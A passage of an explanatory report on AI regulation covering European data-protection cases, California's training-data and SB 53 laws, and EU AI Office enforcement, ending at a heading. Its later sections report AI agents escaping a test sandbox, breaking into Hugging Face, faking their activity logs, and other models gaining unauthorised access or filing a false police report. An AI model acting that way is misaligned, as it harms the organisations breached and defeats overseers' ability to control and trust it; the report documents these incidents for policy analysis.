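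*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds this reasoning unpersuasive and warns that it leaves a gap in enforcement when new products launch. A company could release a chatbot across Europe, wait for a regulator to investigate and then move the case by opening an office elsewhere. The effect of such a move depends on what the new lead regulator does. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations, which the judgment left undecided.

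Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine in Europe, which no longer stands. That count is correct for frontier developers, but it leaves out the €5 million fine that Italy's Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika. According to PPC Land, Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that OpenAI had collected personal data for ChatGPT without valid consent from the start.

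### Meta and X train on their users' posts

Meta and X could contact many of the people whose data they wanted, because those people had accounts. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts after Ireland's regulator raised concerns. Meta began the training about a year later than planned, according to Freshfields (2025), a law firm that welcomed the outcome.

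Meta notified users by email or in its apps, and said it would start training AI on adults' public posts on 27 May 2025. It would use both old and new posts unless the user objected. A consumer organisation from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. heise online's *Urgent decision* reported the organisation's arguments that Meta could not simply invoke a legitimate interest, and that the matter was urgent because data are hard to retrieve once a model has been trained on them.

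The court refused on 23 May. It held that Meta had a legitimate purpose and could train on the posts "even without the consent of those affected", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Germany backs Meta's plans for AI data usage* (2025). It took into account that Meta had announced the plan in 2024 and told users how to object. Hamburg's data protection commissioner disagreed with Meta's position and had opened urgent proceedings to delay training on Germans' data by at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). Training still began on schedule.

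The Cologne decision was preliminary and does not bind other courts. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* points out that adults' posts may still contain sensitive data and information about children. A notice in an app also does not reach people who have no account but whose friends have posted about them. Still, the ruling is the best European authority a developer has for training on social media without consent.

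X processed Europeans' public posts to train Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024, before it had reached an agreement with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC made an urgent application to Ireland's High Court, and X agreed to suspend its use of those posts, according to *DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (Data Protection Commission, 2024). On 4 September, X made the undertaking permanent and the court struck out the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024). X paid no fine, and the court never ruled on whether the training had been lawful.

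The undertaking covered only posts processed over a period of less than three months, so it did not settle whether X could train on other posts. In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether training Grok on Europeans' public posts complied with the GDPR (Data Protection Commission, 2025), which suggests it did not think the undertaking had solved the problem.

### Clearview disputes that the law reaches it

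Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of photographs from the web and social media to build a facial recognition service. Police can upload a picture of a stranger and get matching photographs with links to where they appeared. Clearview is not a frontier developer, but its case shows what happens when a company rejects the authority of a country where it has little presence.

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with the French order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview says it has no customers or place of business in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. The GDPR can apply to a foreign company that monitors people's behaviour in the EU, but a regulator still needs a way to collect the fine.

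The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data and stop collecting more. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal overturned the fine and the order in October 2023. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's activities affected people in Britain, but ruled that the law did not cover those activities because the company served foreign governments.

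The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and gave Clearview permission to appeal two months later, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The judges upheld the ICO's jurisdiction and sent the rest of the case back without deciding whether the fine should stand, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) explains. The trade publication Biometric Update wrongly reported in a headline that the tribunal had reinstated the fine.

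Clearview has made more concessions in the United States, where it has offices, customers and assets. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement of claims under Illinois' biometric privacy law and other state laws. The settlement gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at an earlier valuation.

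### What developers must disclose about their data

Data protection rights are of little use to people who do not know what a developer has collected. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data behind any generative AI system that they offer to the public in the state. It covers systems released since January 2022 and lists twelve categories of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Developers must describe their sources, give the approximate number of data points, and say when they collected the data, whether they bought or licensed any of the datasets, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. The statute sets no penalty, so California would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices.

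The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template, published in July 2025, covers the amount of data in broad bands, the main public datasets, and whether the developer used customers' data or AI-generated text. For scraped material, most developers must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

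The EU summary should reveal more about scraping, since California does not require a list of websites. But most people could not learn from either disclosure whether their own words are in a dataset. A woman who writes a small blog could learn from a Californian disclosure that a model's training data include personal information, but her site might be too small to appear in the EU list. The EDPB recommends that developers publish a searchable list of the addresses of scraped pages, which would help her more, but it describes this as good practice rather than a duty.

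Before these laws took effect, the leading developers decided for themselves how much to reveal:

| Document | What it disclosed about training data |
|---|---|
| Meta's paper on the first Llama model (February 2023) | Seven groups of sources with the share of each, and a total of 1.4 trillion tokens |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (March 2023) | Public data, such as internet data, and licensed data, with no details of the dataset |
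| Meta's model card for Llama 4 (April 2025) | Public and licensed data, public Facebook and Instagram posts, conversations with Meta AI, and approximate token counts |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (May 2025) | Public web data up to March 2025, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who opted in, and synthetic data, with no amounts |

Llama's first paper was by far the most informative. It named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source, and the plaintiffs in the *Kadrey* copyright case cited that disclosure when they sued Meta in July 2023. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, described only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for not disclosing GPT-4's training data. The risk of being sued is another obvious reason to disclose little, which makes voluntary disclosure a poor substitute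 for a legal requirement.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

The company makes three constitutional arguments against the law. It says the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. It says the law also takes property without compensation, in breach of the Fifth, because a list of datasets is valuable only while competitors cannot see it. Finally, it says the law is too vague for a developer to know how much detail it requires.

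The trade-secret argument has some merit. A developer may spend heavily to discover which data improve a model, and a rival that read a detailed list could skip that work. The Supreme Court has recognised since 1984 that a trade secret can be property. But AB 2013 requires a summary, and a company can name broad kinds of source without revealing how it filtered or mixed them. xAI's arguments are also slightly in tension, because a vaguer law gives a developer more room to write a summary that reveals nothing.

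On compelled speech, California can cite cases that let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, as on food labels. Courts usually ask whether the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. People choosing a chatbot may want to know whether its maker trained it on personal data, but it is less clear what they would do with the date a developer first used a dataset.

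On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). To obtain a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. The judge criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The state's Department of Justice called the ruling a "key win" and promised to keep defending the law, CGTN (2026) reported.

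The ruling was closer than that reaction suggests. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026), but the March ruling left developers bound by AB 2013 while the case continued. To do better at trial, xAI would probably have to identify specific secrets that a high-level summary would expose and persuade a judge that no lawful summary could omit them.

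## Do developers keep their safety commitments now that California makes them binding?

It is hard to tell, because the developers hold most of the evidence. Before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, researchers who scored developers' safety promises had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by departing from its own safety framework. OpenAI denies the accusation. In November, California sued OpenAI over a break-in by its AI agents, but did so under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

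### What the voluntary promises were worth

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments on AI at the White House. These included testing their models before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft and reporting what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each of the sixteen companies had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven companies got zero.

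A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. A company may guard its weights well and say little about how, since the details would help a thief. Another company could score well by describing good practices that its staff ignore. The study is therefore better evidence of the companies' openness than of their behavior.

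Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

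| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for combining the companies' best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

These scores are low, but the scale is demanding. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also led the paper that supplied the benchmark. A company might reasonably object that nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods. The right-hand column is a partial reply to that objection. A company that copied the strongest commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, where seven of the twelve companies got zero for internal audit.

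Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so the company with the strongest framework could be breaking more of its promises than the company with the weakest.

A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise before it has to keep it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Stelling and colleagues also found weakened commitments, and noted that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless companies log and explain their changes.

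### What SB 53 requires at each stage

Senator Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. A developer that keeps its promises should no longer be at a competitive disadvantage to one that drops them.

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review at least once a year |
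| Publish a report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months by default |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery |
| Report an incident that puts people in imminent danger | All frontier developers | 24 hours |
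| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Leave protected whistleblowers free to speak | All frontier developers | At all times |

Later fine-tuning counts toward the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, as does the first training run, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained 2026*. The $500 million revenue test for large developers includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a giant company counts as large.

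A large developer must publish its safety framework. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must cover, among other things, national and international standards, independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and incident response. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Those reasons should give outsiders the explanations that Stelling and colleagues found missing, but the law does not stop a company from weakening its framework.

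When a developer releases a model, it must publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part, as Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* explains. The law does not require large developers to hire outside evaluators.

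Developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The public may not hear about them, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after industry lobbying, including by requiring developers to report hacks only in cases of physical harm.

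SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), published by a San Francisco news site, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies.

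"Illusion" is a little strong, because older state law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, including violations of SB 53. A salesman who learned that his company was ignoring its framework could report it safely. The narrow definition matters when he reports something dangerous that broke no law, because he would then have much less protection.

Developers may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. Any penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to a cap of $1 million.

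### Companies write the rule they have to follow

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address certain subjects but leaves most of the content to the company. Suppose one developer writes that it will stop training if a model passes a named test of hacking ability, and another writes that it may consider stopping, as appropriate, if it judges the risk to be severe. If both continue training after their models pass the test, the first has broken the law, while the second can say that it considered stopping and decided not to.

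Much of the language in real frameworks resembles the second company's. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies described major decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that it was often unclear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers also noted that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

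Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defends the design because it lets companies experiment while the science is new. That flexibility is an advantage when nobody knows which safety tests work best.

Even a clear promise is hard to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful that the state can verify companies' claims, though they too want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Contributors to their report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state's emergency office. They know the system well, but some of them have a stake in it.

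### Did OpenAI break its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was treating the model as capable enough to help cause serious harm through hacking.

The framework requires special safeguards for models at that level, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These are meant to prevent harmful behavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

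OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

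So there is a dispute about what the text means and another about what the model could do. If OpenAI did leave out the safeguards, the possible results are as follows:

| Reading of the framework | Model had long-range autonomy | Model lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards (Midas Project) | Violation | Violation |
| High cyber risk triggers them only together with autonomy (OpenAI) | Violation | No violation |

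OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that might pursue its own ends is more dangerous if it can work for days without supervision than if it stops after each short task. But the company wrote the framework and could have added the condition before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI. When the state seeks a penalty, they are more inclined to read an unclear text in the defendant's favor. A safety framework resembles both cases, since the company drafts it and the state can punish a breach. But if a judge simply accepted the developer's own explanation, an unclear framework would be safer for a company than a clear one.

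OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its internal experts, and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That shows the earlier model did better than its rivals, but not that it had the level of autonomy the framework was meant to cover. The more serious problem is that OpenAI made the safeguards depend on an ability that it could not reliably measure and that it assessed itself.

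Good faith might not save OpenAI if its reading is wrong, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements and not departures from a framework.

Nolan reported that California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. On 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

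### The break-in at Hugging Face

By the time of that hearing, California had a more serious incident to consider, the July break-in at Hugging Face. To test the models' hacking skills, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models worked as agents, using software tools to pursue a task with little human direction. They were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an environment cut off from the open internet.

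The agents escaped, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board that others had set up, and about 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reported. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED. The agents had gained access to five customer datasets.

OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53, according to the state. At the August hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody died or was injured, and the damage fell far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

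KQED gives another reason, that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but this probably overstates the exclusion. SB 53 exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it, and this was a test of hacking. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. But OpenAI would have had to report that only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. The official's answer is defensible, though less clearly so than it first appears.

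Most of what the public knows came from OpenAI and from investigators it gave access to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, published a report in late August. OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it could not establish whether OpenAI had been careless.

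Wiener says that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the incident. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. An auditor might have noticed a weak sandbox, but a yearly audit could also have missed a flaw that the agents exploited within weeks. More plausibly, SB 1047 would have produced a better record of what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53.

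### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His office had already negotiated with the company over its 2025 restructuring, and European regulators were asking about the same incidents. None of what follows has yet been tested at trial.

California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, removed their protections during experiments and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, he says, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' computers. He also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems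 inside OpenAI.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public. The company had assured them that it tested its models under strict control, but he says it broke its own internal policies and went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He blames a culture that puts growth before safety.

Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total does not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. Some may have been brief escapes that harmed nobody, and others may have been worse than the public ones.

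Bonta says he cannot tell because OpenAI will not give him the details. His office served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, the state still lacked basic facts about the incidents four months after the attack. However, companies often dispute how much a subpoena requires, and a judge may find some of OpenAI's objections proper.

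He is asking the court for several things:

- orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant
- the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly
- the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations

The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. It would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, and could be far higher if it counted each misleading statement to each customer. The orders may matter more, because they could change how OpenAI tests every later model.

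OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. A statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) said the company had also notified the organisations affected.

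OpenAI is right that it is not the only developer whose models have gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed such incidents. That may be a reason to investigate them as well, but it does not rebut the claims that OpenAI missed warnings and misled its customers. Those claims depend on what OpenAI's staff knew and when.

### Is California using SB 53?

Bonta's case apparently relies mainly on laws other than SB 53. The caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance statute. SB 53's duties for developers are in a separate part of California's business code, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows, and neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs mention them. Bonta seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million.

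Bonta could still rely on SB 53 without seeking its penalty. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, and a plaintiff can use it to enforce a duty under another statute, so Bonta could argue that OpenAI competed unfairly by violating SB 53.

The limits of SB 53 plausibly explain his choice. The state's own emergency office had said the hack was not reportable, which would have undermined a claim that OpenAI should have reported it. A claim that OpenAI departed from its framework would require a specific promise that the company had clearly broken, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how much people can disagree about whether a company has done that. SB 53 bans misleading statements only about catastrophic risk, whereas unfair-competition law covers deception about any part of the business. SB 53 also provides for fines but not for court orders to change how a company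 tests its models.

The older laws also pose difficulties. A public nuisance interferes with a right that a community or a large number of people share. California has applied the idea broadly before, as in 2017, when an appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in people's homes. But that paint was already in the homes, and OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed a few organisations and not the public at large. Bonta answers that another escape could threaten anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection, but he will have to persuade a judge that this future danger is real enough to count as a public nuisance.

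### Other suits under general law

Four days before Bonta sued, Platkin LLP, the law firm of a former New Jersey attorney general, posted its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) on behalf of Public Citizen and three other non-profits. The complaint names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, and lists incidents including a false report by an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police. The groups rely on the same unfair-competition law as Bonta, but private plaintiffs, unlike the Attorney General, have to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct.

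Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack, alleging that ChatGPT endangers its users. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable.

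## How have European regulators enforced their rules on AI developers?

European regulators have investigated AI developers extensively but reached very few decisions. By early December 2026, the AI Office had questioned leading developers about their security and safety incidents, but it had not announced any model evaluations, corrective orders or fines under the AI Act. British and EU investigations into sexualised images made with Grok both began in January, and neither had produced a finding.

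### Two tiers of duty

The AI Act places some duties on every developer of a general-purpose model and more on those whose models pose systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. A developer can argue that a model above the Act's threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can classify a model below it as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

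| Duty | Which models |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | All, except open-source models without systemic risk |
| Give technical information to companies that build on the model | All, except open-source models without systemic risk |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All |
| Publish a summary of the training content | All |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Systemic risk only |
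| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk only |
| Record and report serious incidents | Systemic risk only |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | Systemic risk only |

The European Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The AI Act's upper tier goes further than SB 53 in one important respect. California can penalise a large developer for departing from its own safety framework, but the AI Office can also object that the framework itself was inadequate, so a developer that followed a weak framework could comply with SB 53 and still break the AI Act.

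### What a company gains by signing the Code

The Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific commitments. For example, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the Code sets deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk.

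A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. The AI Office then focuses on whether the company is keeping its commitments, and may count those commitments in the company's favour when setting a fine. The Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

A company that does not sign the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the Code and explain any gaps. The Commission also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about its operations.

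Most leading Western developers signed the Code, and Meta was the main exception. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. He predicted it would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency. It called the copyright chapter over-reach. Neither company had changed its position by the end of July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press.

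Kaplan was partly right that the Code goes beyond the Act. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, and the Code also commits signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators in most cases. Signatories also commit to reducing the risk that a model's answers infringe copyright, in addition to having the copyright policy that the Act requires.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but it may influence how the AI Office judges companies that do not sign. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes that the office expects them to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Strictly, a company that has not signed needs to comply only with the Act. If officials judge companies by the Code anyway, Meta gains less from refusing to sign than it seems.

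### The AI Office's powers

The Commission acts through the AI Office and has had the following powers since 2 August 2026.

| Power | What it allows | Announced use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents and answers from a developer | First used on 24 August |
| Evaluate a model | Test the model or inspect its source code, with help from outside experts | None |
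| Order corrective measures | Make the developer meet its duties or reduce a serious systemic risk | None |
| Remove a model from the market | Restrict access to it in the EU, withdraw it or recall it | None |
| Fine the developer | Take up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that officials can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

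The Commission can evaluate a model only if the developer's answers are not enough to judge its compliance, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate. The AI Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such an investigation by raising an alert. The Commission must also consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The Commission can fine a developer without first exhausting its other options. It can do so for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to comply with the rules. This gives developers a reason to take its initial requests seriously.

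Losing the European market could cost a large developer more than a fine. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The threat is credible for a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, but much weaker for a model whose weights are free to download, because nobody can retrieve the copies.

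### What the AI Office has done so far

In its August requests, the Commission asked developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative and says that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

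According to the European Commission, Virkkunen gave more detail on 9 October, when the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The office asked about security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. It also asked about outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The EU's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It asked about the Hugging Face break-in and tests in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. The office sent the requests after finding that the documents the two companies had volunteered did not contain enough information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

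In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission will have grounds to evaluate the models itself.

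The AI Office has few people to do that work. In late July it had 145 staff, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, said about 35 people worked on enforcement. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, according to Tech Policy Press, though McNeil reported that the office was adding those people.

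### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its developer places it on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exclusion exempts the summer's break-ins from the Act, but legal experts disagree, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI's test may not meet that definition, even though its agents reached real computers, because OpenAI meant to run the test inside a sandbox and breaking into Hugging Face was not the agents' intended purpose.

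The duties themselves give the Commission a better argument. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run. If the exclusion covered everything that happens before release, the reference to development would have little effect.

The answer probably depends on what the developer does with the model:

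| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A model already on sale in the EU escapes during a later test | Probably, because the exclusion covers only testing before release |
| A model escapes during a test and the developer later releases it in the EU | Disputed, though the duty to address risks from development favours the Commission |
| A model escapes during a test and the developer never releases it | Probably not |

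OpenAI's case may belong in the first row. The models that attacked Hugging Face included OpenAI's flagship, Sol, according to The Next Web. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exclusion would not clearly help OpenAI. The company could still argue that the version it tested, with safety filters switched off, was never on the market.

Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act. OpenAI may have done so out of caution, without conceding that it had to. The notice gave the Commission an official account of an incident that California's emergency office considered too minor to require reporting under SB 53.

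OpenAI could also argue that a fine for the July break-in would be retroactive. Its duties under the Act already applied in July, but the Commission could not fine it until August. The Commission's questions about what the companies have changed since the break-in avoid this problem because they concern present conduct.

### The Grok images

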